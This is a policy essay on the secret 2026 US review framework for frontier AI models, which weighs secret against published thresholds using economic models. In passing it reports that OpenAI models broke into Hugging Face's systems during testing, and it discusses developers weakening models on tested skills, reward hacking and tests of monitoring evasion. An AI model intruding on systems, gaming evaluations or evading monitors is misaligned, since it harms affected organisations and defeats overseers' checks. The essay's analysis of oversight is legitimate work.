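The general release followed on 9 July. The White House said that week that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report of 8 July that the administration had approved the release. If officials did approve it, they made a decision they could be asked to explain; if they did not, OpenAI held back its main product for almost two weeks in response to a mere request.

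The order's 30-day limit would not have shortened the delay much. By OpenAI's account, about six weeks passed between its first previews for the government and the public release. The limit applies only before trusted partners get a model, so it would not have covered the final 13 days, when the partners had GPT-5.6 but the public did not. De Mooy concluded from the episode that nobody had defined when the waiting period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends.

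### A finished framework that few people have read

While these releases were under way, officials were writing the framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. One request that has become public was to continue A/B testing (giving different users different versions of a model and comparing the results) without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

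The order required officials to involve developers, so consulting some was proper. Yet three competitors were able to change the terms of a review that other developers had not seen. The exemption they won might suit a small developer just as well, but a small developer might also have asked for something else, such as help paying for secure storage.

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* carried a similar confirmation. The government's later index of withheld records supports the claim, listing the finished document with a date of 31 July. The order had set the same deadline for the classified threshold, but the official's published remarks were about the framework and do not establish whether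 the NSA Director had decided on a threshold by then.

The White House briefed companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, and describes the document discussed as the current draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Nolan adds Google to the list and reports that those present agreed to the arrangement.

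Accounts also differ on how much the largest companies knew beforehand. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details of the framework before the meeting, although three of the four had commented on a draft. Semafor's sources may have meant the final text, in which case even the best-informed companies did not know which of their edits officials had kept until the briefing.

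The White House declined to comment to Axios on its plan not to publish the framework. The official who had called the material unclassified said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini could not establish whether the administration's motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

### What sources said about coverage

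The fullest description of the framework, in Axios' *Scoop*, comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release.

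If this account is accurate, companies in the briefing still could not tell where the threshold was. "State-of-the-art" is a relative term. *Frontier AI Auditing* also defines frontier AI relative to the best models, but it includes a limit of one year behind them. Without such a limit, a developer whose model is slightly weaker than its competitors' cannot tell whether the model counts as state-of-the-art. The condition about national security risks also seems broader than the order, which calls for benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking but helpful to someone designing a weapon might meet the national security condition but not the cyber benchmarks.

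The missing definitions may exist outside the framework. The order puts the threshold alongside the classified benchmarking process, and the people who spoke to Axios may have seen only the framework, so the NSA could have a precise cut-off that officials did not discuss at a staff-level meeting. The public record is also consistent with officials never having agreed on a cut-off and deciding model by model.

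The leak adds to the confusion about who decides. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as letting the NSA Director both set the standard and judge each model by it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on the developers for money. Axios' sources, however, said various officials would conduct the review rather than a single office. Their review could inform a decision by the Director, but no public document explains how.

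Excluding open models removes uncertainty for American companies that publish their weights, since they can infer from the leak that they do not have to submit them. It also creates a gap in coverage that includes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to outrank Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. National Law Review reported that Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights. A voluntary US framework could hardly have reached a Chinese developer, but it could have reached an American open model of the same strength. With the exclusion, coverage can depend as much on how a model is released as on its capabilities.

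Crossing the threshold has larger consequences than the order's text suggests. According to Axios, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review of up to 30 days, and employees would have limited access to it. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. On that reading, a developer that uses its newest model to write code would lose some of that use for up to a month. Companies that have not seen the framework cannot estimate this loss, even if they are sure their model is covered.

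Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This suits a company that wants to keep experimental versions to itself, but it delays the decision on whether a model is covered, even though the order promised developers an answer for models "under development". A review just before launch also comes too late to prevent harm during testing, a danger that was in the news that week. OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing, and that an unreleased model was partly responsible.

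### Who has taken part

Companies can take part without saying so, so any public list of participants is incomplete. The clearest example of participation since the framework was finished is OpenAI's submission of Astra, which Altman disclosed in early September. On 30 June Anthropic promised early access, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but both statements came before the framework was finished.

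Altman called the Astra review "productive", according to CBS News, and had used the same word for the GPT-5.6 negotiations in July. His praise is weak evidence about the quality of the process, because a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to be polite. His first public reaction to the GPT-5.6 restrictions, in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, began with "Bad news".

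Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories outside the process fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Others saw an advantage in being excluded, since a company trying to catch up would face one less hurdle. Semafor noted that companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to opt in to a procedure they had not read. These accounts do not name the companies, so it is difficult to judge how common each view is or whether any of the companies has a model near the threshold.

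The named critics are mostly advocacy groups. In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Public Citizen. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) explains their argument that review is a burden, and that a company that knows the rules in advance can build for them while its competitors have to guess. The claim is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that a company delayed a model or lost a customer because it had not seen the framework. The Next Web suggests that the administration could answer most of the complaint by briefing open-source developers.

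### The testing center's public reports

De Mooy relayed a claim that, days after the June order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments. If this is true, the secrecy would be much broader. A complete stop would have removed the main civilian source of government information about what current models can do.

The center's later work is inconsistent with a complete stop. According to National Law Review, in July the center judged GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier, and called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. The report of a stop may have been mistaken, officials may have changed their minds, or the instruction may have covered only American models under review before release.

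The last explanation is the easiest to reconcile with the framework. GLM-5.2 was an already public, open-weight model from a Chinese developer, so the assessment revealed nothing about a US company's unreleased product or about the classified benchmarks. It shows only that the center could still publish on some models. A published report on Astra would be much stronger evidence that the center could still inform the public about the models the order concerns.

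### The accord and the months without a text

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

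The accord does not need a threshold because it applies only to the companies that signed it. A signatory can hire an auditor without waiting for the NSA to classify its model. Companies that did not sign have no commitments under the accord, even if their models are stronger. Microsoft attended the August briefing but is not among the six signatories. The accord describes its subject as companies "training and deploying frontier models", but it lets the signatories decide which of their models qualify.

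The deadlines that followed concern how the companies are organised more than what their models can do. On 3 December the White House said that the signatories would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and would have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these commitments, none of which involves defining covered frontier models. The minimum standards could still lead to a definition, because an auditor checking a company's controls needs to know which models they apply to.

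Meanwhile, the framework stayed unpublished. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects companies that also work with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. In response to a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, the government refused at the end of October to release the framework.

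On 4 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of a new federal AI task force, said the task force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to US AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Michael gave no details. A complete list of existing laws and regulations could still leave out the classified threshold, because the framework is voluntary and is neither a law nor a regulation. By early December no official or leaked text of the framework was public, and the August account from unnamed sources was still the most detailed description of what it covers.

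### What one case can show

The clearest finding is that large developers have joined a process whose rules the public cannot read. But OpenAI, the only developer known to have submitted a model since August, had commented on a draft and attended the briefing. Its participation is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would submit a model under rules it had not seen itself. A better test would be whether a developer that officials never briefed submits a model, and no such developer has publicly said that it did.

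Pressure from export controls complicates even the finding about OpenAI. The Center for American Progress argues that once companies had seen what happened to Anthropic, the review became voluntary in name only. The order of events supports part of this argument. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with officials since about late May, and Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. This cooperation began before the 12 June letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. But two weeks after the letter, OpenAI accepted a customer list and Anthropic promised further early access, and fear of a similar order may well explain both. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A company can agree to a request voluntarily and still do so partly because it has seen the alternative.

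Anthropic's case is even harder to interpret, because the company was already in a legal and political fight with the administration. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the government's conduct, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Without the evidence behind the letter, outsiders can't tell whether it was motivated by a real security concern, the earlier fight, or both.

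The uncertainty is well documented, but secrecy caused only some of it. In June, before the rules existed, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions that left companies unsure what to expect. In August, the people who had been briefed said the main terms were not clearly defined. Publishing the text would have helped excluded companies learn that open models were exempt and how a review works, but developers of closed models still could not have used it to determine whether they were over the threshold.

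The case also lacks a good comparison. The same large developers fall under published compute thresholds in the EU and California, but the duties there are different. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, while under the US process it is asked to hand over an unreleased model and possibly delay a launch. A company might comply more readily with the first duty than with the second even if both thresholds were public.

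De Mooy has asked for yearly unclassified figures on how many models the government reviews, how long the reviews take and how they end. Those figures would show outsiders whether reviews stay within 30 days and whether any developer besides the largest takes part, without requiring the NSA to reveal any test items.

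## The reasons given for and against secrecy, tested with formal models

The arguments over a secret threshold are mostly predictions about how developers will behave. Supporters of secrecy expect developers to exploit a threshold they know. Critics expect secrecy to make developers plan badly and stop trusting the officials who set the threshold. Economists have studied the choice between secrecy and disclosure for about forty years, in cases such as speed traps, polluting factories and bank examinations. Their models give fairly definite answers once they specify which part of the threshold the regulator hides.

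### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to explain its choice to Axios, so the best arguments for it come from other people, some of them critics.

One argument for secrecy, specific to hacking, is that a cyber benchmark reveals information about the government that wrote it. If a test item requires a model to break into a certain type of industrial controller, a foreign intelligence service that reads the item learns that the NSA considers the attack feasible and worries about it. Hickok grants this point. A Semafor column went a little further, arguing that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, and that a government would want to keep its knowledge of cyber offence and defence private anyway. It also admitted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and that an entirely secret process does not inspire confidence.

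This is a strong reason to hide test items and detailed results, but a weaker reason to hide the cut-off. An adversary who knows that a model becomes covered when it completes 30% of the tasks has learned very little if the tasks are secret. The argument is no reason to hide how long a review takes or how to appeal.

Test items also lose value once they are public, even if nobody intends to cheat, because developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a task and its solution are online, the next model may be trained on both, and its score would then partly reflect memorization. Critics of the order hardly dispute this.

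The broadest argument for secrecy is that people can game a rule when they know exactly what it measures. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this argument back to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted candidates for the civil service not to know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would study all of it. In one of their modern examples, some US law schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test scores that count in a published ranking, and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In another, health service organisations in England gamed a published list of performance indicators so persistently that two researchers proposed making the assessment more random. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just short of a compute cut-off, or weaken a model on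 exactly the skills that officials test.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how far developers could game perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that perplexity would be the main measure for these limits.

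To measure it, a tester gives the model a text that it has not seen and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that really came next. The average loss over N tokens is:

loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, so both fall as predictions improve. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to resolve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. OpenAI expects more transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7.

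Loss has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but did not think it sufficient as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

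According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. Kaplan also cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Developers under a cap on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

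Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Losses are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measured its own on text held out from its internal codebase, so other companies cannot run the same test, and their own tests would use different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the laboratories' scores directly comparable. It also reported that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

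This supports the claim that developers can get round a single public number, but it gives much less support to secrecy as the remedy. A secret limit of 0.89 would still have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, because the fault lies in the quantity measured. The alternatives that IT之家 lists from Kaplan's reply add measures that don't require a secret limit: benchmarks after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

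### The case for publication

Developers and their customers cannot plan for a threshold they cannot see. De Mooy points to the universities, health systems and banks that build on frontier models. When the government suspended Anthropic's models in June, these institutions discovered that the government could cut off a critical supplier without published criteria or a defined process for restoring access. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would want to know which was more likely to face a review, and at present nobody outside the process can tell it.

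Secrecy also benefits those close to the officials, as the organisations that wrote to the White House in September argued. De Mooy makes the same complaint about early access to covered models, which roughly 100 organisations receive. The government has published no criteria for joining them, and smaller firms and universities have no standing to negotiate a place.

Errors are harder to find in a closed process. Hickok observes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and requires no unclassified summary for lawmakers. In its statement *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison does not fully support the group's case, because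 the Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its stress-test models until 2018, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) notes.

De Mooy argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand. She wants developers to receive written notice of the evidence, reasoning and standard behind a decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and to be able to appeal to a different authority. A developer told only that its model "meets the designation" could say that it disagrees, but could not point out a specific error, such as the examiners counting one flaw twice.

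The most general objection is that secrecy would undermine trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) predicted that unaccountable governance of AI would probably reduce public confidence in the government. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that the coalition called disclosure of the review process a "fundamental responsibility". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected, in a post quoted by Forlini, to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Hickok expects foreign governments to distrust models certified by an intelligence agency and to look for other suppliers. These forecasts are plausible, but none of the critics offers data for them.

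The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The best arguments for secrecy are for protecting test items and detailed scores, while most complaints about secrecy concern the procedure, the criteria and the designations. A government could satisfy much of what both sides want by keeping the first group secret and publishing the second. The two sides do conflict over the cut-off, because developers need to know it to plan but can also use it to stay just below the threshold.

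### Speed traps and secret test items

The economist Edward Lazear studied a version of the problem in 2006, in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Imagine Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V by speeding on a mile and pays a fine K if an officer is there. If the police announce their positions, and the fine is larger than the gain, drivers slow down on the G watched miles and speed on all the others. If the police keep their positions secret, every mile carries the same risk, and drivers obey everywhere as long as:

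K × G/Z > V

When the inequality fails, drivers speed everywhere, including past the officers. So secrecy produces either full compliance or none, while announcing the officers' positions guarantees a modest amount. Lazear concluded that the police should hide when officers are plentiful or fines are high, and announce their positions when officers are few and fines are low.

The model also applies fairly well to test items. Suppose there are 100 dangerous hacking skills, officials can test for ten of them without revealing which, and removing or safeguarding each skill costs a developer 1 unit. If the penalty for failing on a tested skill is 20 units, the expected penalty for each neglected skill is 20 × 10/100 = 2, and the developer deals with all 100. If the penalty is only 5 units, the expected penalty is 0.5, and the developer deals with none. In that case officials would do better to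 announce the ten skills, since the developer would then fix those ten.

Lazear's model is hard to apply to the US process because the size of the penalty, K, is unclear. The framework is voluntary, so there is no formal penalty, and Lazear's reasoning favours publishing the list when K is very low. But the informal penalty might be as large as the suspension Anthropic suffered in June, which would favour secrecy. Lazear applied the same logic to schools, arguing that pupils who find learning hard learn more if they know what the exam will cover, and that strong pupils should not be told. A small developer with two security engineers may be like the struggling pupils, and would get more done with a list.

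In Lazear's model, drivers know the speed limit, the fine and the number of police officers, but not where the officers are. They need this information to work out that speeding isn't worth the risk. The model therefore supports keeping test items secret in a process whose rules are otherwise public. It does not support a secret cut-off, which would be more like hiding the speed limit.

### An uncertain cut-off

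*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, is a better guide to the effects of a hidden cut-off. Calfee and Craswell returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They were writing about courts, which apply words such as "reasonable" that nobody can translate into a number beforehand, but the mathematics is the same when an agency has a number and won't disclose it.

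A firm chooses how far to go, x. Going further earns it a benefit B(x) and imposes harm L(x) on other people. The firm does not know the legal limit, but it knows how likely each possible limit is, and F(x) is the probability that the limit lies below x. If it turns out to have gone too far, it pays for all the harm. Its expected profit is:

P(x) = B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

To see whether the firm goes too far or holds back too much, Calfee and Craswell work out the slope of this profit at x*, the level that is best for society as a whole:

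[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

Here L′ is the extra harm from going one step further, and F′ is the extra probability of being over the limit. The firm pays nothing with probability 1 − F(x*), so it ignores that share of the extra harm, which pushes it to go too far. But stepping back a little also reduces its chance of having to pay L(x*), which may be a large sum, and this can make it hold back too much. The firm goes too far if the total is positive and holds back too much if it is negative.

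Legal errors in both directions need not cancel out, though some earlier writers had apparently concluded that they do. Calfee and Craswell give a case in which the firm's guesses are spread evenly around the right limit and the firm is still quite likely to overcomply.

The burden of an AI review does not depend much on how far a model is over the line. A developer whose model is barely covered faces up to 30 days of government access, as does one whose model is far beyond the cut-off. Calfee and Craswell's formula for a fixed fine K fits this better:

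P(x) = B(x) − K × F(x)

The firm goes one step further as long as the extra benefit is larger than K times the extra probability of being caught. Under the model's assumptions, firms care only about the average outcome, not risk, they all have the same benefits and cause the same harm, and each knows the odds for every possible limit.

### A worked example

Suppose that each unit of capability is worth 1 to a developer, up to 115 units, and any further capability is worth nothing. Models at or above a published cut-off of 100 units must undergo review, which costs the developer 30 through delay and secure storage. A model of 115 units would net 115 − 30 = 85, while a model just below the cut-off would net almost 100, so the developer stops just below it. Stopping there to avoid review is an example of bunching, which economists have measured in real industries.

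Now the regulator hides the cut-off, and the developer believes that it could be anywhere from 80 to 120 with equal probability. The chance that a model of x units is over the line is (x − 80)/40, so the expected value is:

x − 30 × (x − 80)/40

The developer's expected payoff is 80 at 80 units and 115 − 26.25 = 88.75 at 115 units. Each extra unit earns 1 but raises the chance of review by 1/40, an expected loss of 30/40 = 0.75. The developer therefore gains 0.25 per extra unit and goes all the way to 115.

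If the review costs 60, an extra unit still earns 1 but now adds 60/40 = 1.5 to the expected cost. Each unit above 80 therefore costs the developer more than it earns, so the developer stays at 80. With a published cut-off, it would have stopped just below 100, as before.

| Cost of review | Published cut-off of 100 | Hidden cut-off, believed to lie between 80 and 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Stops just below 100 (worth 100; going to 115 would give 85) | Goes to 115 (expected 88.75; stopping at 80 would give 80) |
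| 60 | Stops just below 100 (worth 100; going to 115 would give 55) | Stops at 80 (worth 80; going to 115 would give 62.50) |

The developer switches from one behaviour to the other when the review costs 40, the width of the range of cut-offs it considers possible. If the review costs less than that, hiding the cut-off ends the bunching. If it costs more, hiding the cut-off deters too much. With a true cut-off of 100, the developer gives up 20 units of capability that the regulator considered harmless enough to leave alone.

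Whether ending bunching helps the regulator depends on its goal. If the NSA wants to examine strong models before release, secrecy helps, because the NSA will almost certainly review a model of 115 units but would never review one of 99. If it wants to limit capabilities, secrecy is counterproductive, because the developer builds a stronger model than it would have if it had known the threshold.

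The developer does worse under secrecy in both rows, with 88.75 or 80 instead of 100. This agrees with a later result by the law professors Baker and Raskolnikov. Their *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that legal uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger violations are more likely to attract it. Companies near a hidden threshold will therefore complain whether or not secrecy serves the public, so their complaints are poor evidence about its merits.

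The example also suggests that a regulator insisting on secrecy should make its reviews less burdensome, because the burden of review makes the developer retreat. The terms that Axios' sources described in August, with restricted staff access and detailed logs, increase that burden.

Calfee and Craswell offer another remedy, which is to remove the sudden jump in liability at the limit. If a firm just over the limit paid almost nothing, and paid more the further it went, it would have no reason to stay well below the limit. They find that firms never overcomply under such a rule. For AI, this would mean a two-day check for a model slightly over the threshold and the full 30 days for one far above it. However, firms that might escape liability altogether would still undercomply somewhat.

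### Hidden weights

Bentham's argument is about effort across several subjects, which the models of speed traps and a single cut-off don't capture. Ederer and colleagues model it with an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. If the employer publishes a pay scheme that adds up points for each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Ederer and colleagues show that no such scheme can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if the employer offers a menu of schemes to choose from.

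The employer can do better by tossing a coin. Write x₁ and x₂ for the results on the two tasks, a for the basic salary, and b and c for a high and a low rate of pay. The worker knows that one of two formulas will apply, but not which:

pay = a + b·x₁ + c·x₂  or  pay = a + c·x₁ + b·x₂

The gap between the two is (b − c) × (x₁ − x₂), which is zero when the worker has done equally well at both tasks. Balancing effort therefore insures the worker against the coin flip. A risk-averse worker will want that insurance, and will want it more as the difference between b and c grows.

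In AI, the tasks might be reducing cyber risk and reducing biological risk. If a regulator published how much weight it gives each task, a developer would work on whichever is easier for it. If the developer knew only that both count, it would have to work on both. The EU's Annex XIII is a little like this, since it lists the criteria for designating a model but not their weights.

But secrecy also costs the employer money here, because a worker who dislikes risk wants higher pay for bearing it. In the model, openness is always better for the employer if the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier, or if the employer doesn't much need balance between the tasks. It is also always better if the worker doesn't mind risk enough, because the coin toss then changes little and all the effort still goes into the easier task. Hidden weights are better when the worker only slightly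 prefers one task, or when the worker is very averse to risk and the employer can measure results accurately.

Some of these conditions may hold for AI. Developers know more than officials about which risks are easy to reduce, and a government needs balanced safeguards across different risks, since excellent cyber safeguards do nothing about a biological threat. It is less clear how risk-averse a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is, or whether anyone can measure dangerous capabilities accurately.

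A more serious doubt about applying this result is that Ederer and colleagues restrict the employer to formulas that add up points, because more complicated pay schemes are hard to describe and optimise. A safety regulator could instead announce a simple rule that a developer must pass every test. Success in cybersecurity would then not make up for a failure in biology, so the developer would have to work on both even though it knew the rule.

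### Secret stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Regulators must decide whether to show banks the statistical model they use to estimate how loans and securities lose value. This is close to the AI case because the regulator hides its scoring method.

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find a fault on each side. If the regulator reveals its model, banks game the test by choosing assets that the model treats too kindly. If the regulator keeps the model secret, banks may stay away from socially useful investments because they are afraid of failing. The fear is easy to express in a simplified form. Let G be the bank's gain from an investment if it passes, C the cost of failing and p the probability that the hidden model fails it. The bank invests only if:

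(1 − p) × G > p × C

With a gain of 10 and a failure cost of 30, the bank invests only if p is below 25%. At 30%, it does not invest, even if the investment is sound.

The regulator can solve this without disclosing anything by making the test easier. If that reduces p to 20%, the expected gain of 8 exceeds the expected loss of 6, and the bank invests. The drawback of keeping the model secret this way is that an easier test also lets through some bad investments. The published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that some disclosure may still be best even when the regulator can adjust the difficulty, for instance if banks are very willing to take risks or if a shortage of capital would not do much damage. Within the simpler class of disclosure rules, the best one has the regulator reveal its information only on one side of a cutoff value.

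A model that finds software flaws so that defenders can repair them is the AI equivalent of a useful investment. A developer that fears a review of unknown severity may build something less useful to defenders instead, and nobody would notice the loss because the more useful model would never have existed. Leitner and Williams' reasoning implies that the NSA should therefore set its secret cut-off higher than it would set a public one.

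Their conditions for disclosure conflict when applied to AI. Developers racing each other are very willing to take risks, which favours revealing part of the test, but the enormous damage a missed cyberweapon could do favours keeping the test secret.

### A public screen with classified tests

De Mooy proposes combining the two camps' approaches, with a public screen and classified tests behind it. The screen could be based on compute or a described capability. She takes the idea from export controls, where the government has long published figures such as encryption key lengths while keeping its assessment methods secret.

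Under her proposal, each review would have a maximum length, and the developer could release the model if the time ran out. Officials who wanted to hold a model back for longer would have to name a legal power and state their reasons. Each review would end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law.

In the worked example, suppose the screen is public and set at 80, and the cut-off for a full review is secret and lies between 80 and 120. A developer whose model exceeds the screen must do a little paperwork, and a full review costs 30. The developer can stay just below the screen and earn 80, or build the model of 115 units and expect to earn 88.75 minus the cost of the paperwork. It will build the larger model if the paperwork costs less than 8.75. If the paperwork costs more than that, developers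 will bunch just below the screen.

If a full review costs 60, the screen makes no difference and the developer stays at 80. With a public screen, a developer knows that an assessment is coming but still fears what follows. De Mooy's time limit and automatic release matter here because they cap the cost of the review, and in the example secrecy over-deters only when this cost is high. Officials who adopted the screen without the time limit would lose much of the benefit.

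Choosing a screen is harder now than when the EU and US governments wrote their compute figures. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less, according to Kaplan's figures as reported by IT之家. A screen at 10^26 would have let most of them pass without an assessment. De Mooy anticipates this problem and calls compute a screen, not a definition of risk. She would add checks for significant changes after training, release of the weights, and how widely people use the model, along with a power to update the criteria. Each addition closes a gap but makes it slightly harder for a developer to predict whether the screen will catch its model.

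### Where the models fit AI badly

All four formal models leave out contact between the regulator and the regulated. In Lazear's, for example, drivers do not ask the police where they are. Under the 2026 order, developers can ask the government whether an AI model is covered, and the largest have been in contact with officials for months. The formal models also describe rules for a large and anonymous population, whereas perhaps half a dozen developers are near the frontier. The NSA could examine every leading AI model, so it does not need to choose which ones to check. It could also change the threshold to suit one company, a possibility that none of the formal models includes.

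The result of the worked example changes when a developer can learn from earlier decisions. Suppose it knows that a model of 90 units was not covered and one of 110 was, so the cut-off must lie between them. With a review cost of 30, each unit between 90 and 110 adds 1/20 to the chance of review and 30/20 = 1.5 to the expected cost, which is more than the unit earns. A model of 115 would certainly be reviewed and would bring in 85 after the review cost. The developer therefore does best to stop at 90. After only two rulings, the bunching has returned, at a lower level than with a published cut-off. The same would happen if officials published only a rough description of the cut-off. A partly hidden cut-off can be worse for a developer than a completely hidden one, unless officials also reduce the cost of review.

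If two identical developers face the hidden range from 80 to 120 and an official privately tells one of them that the cut-off is 100, that company stops just below it and earns 100. Its competitor expects 88.75 if a review costs 30, and earns 80 if a review costs 60. The hint therefore gives the insider an advantage of between 11 and 20 units, or up to a fifth of the value of the model. It also causes the bunching that the regulator introduced secrecy to prevent. Nobody has shown that officials gave any company such a hint in 2026. But they discussed the framework with some developers and not with others, and a staff member who has sat through several reviews can probably guess a good deal about the cut-off.

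The models also assume that firms can choose x exactly. This is realistic for compute, which a developer sets in advance, but much less so for hacking ability, which a developer discovers only after training and can't easily keep just below a threshold. A company could weaken a finished model on the tested skills, but to do that it needs to know the tests more than the threshold. The concern about bunching is therefore better founded for compute thresholds, which governments have so far published, than for the capability threshold that the US government classified.

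The largest departure from the models is that a developer can decline a review, while a driver cannot decline a speeding fine. A developer that crosses the line therefore loses no more than it would by refusing. If it would lose 60 from a review but only 20 in goodwill from a refusal, the developer in the example builds the model of 115 units, expects 115 − 20 × 0.875 = 97.50, and refuses the review if it is covered. Hiding the cut-off then ends the bunching but produces no review. If refusing would instead bring something like the 19 days that Anthropic's Fable 5 spent off the market, the developer may well prefer the review, and the calculation is the same as under a compulsory rule. No public document states what the consequences of refusing would be.

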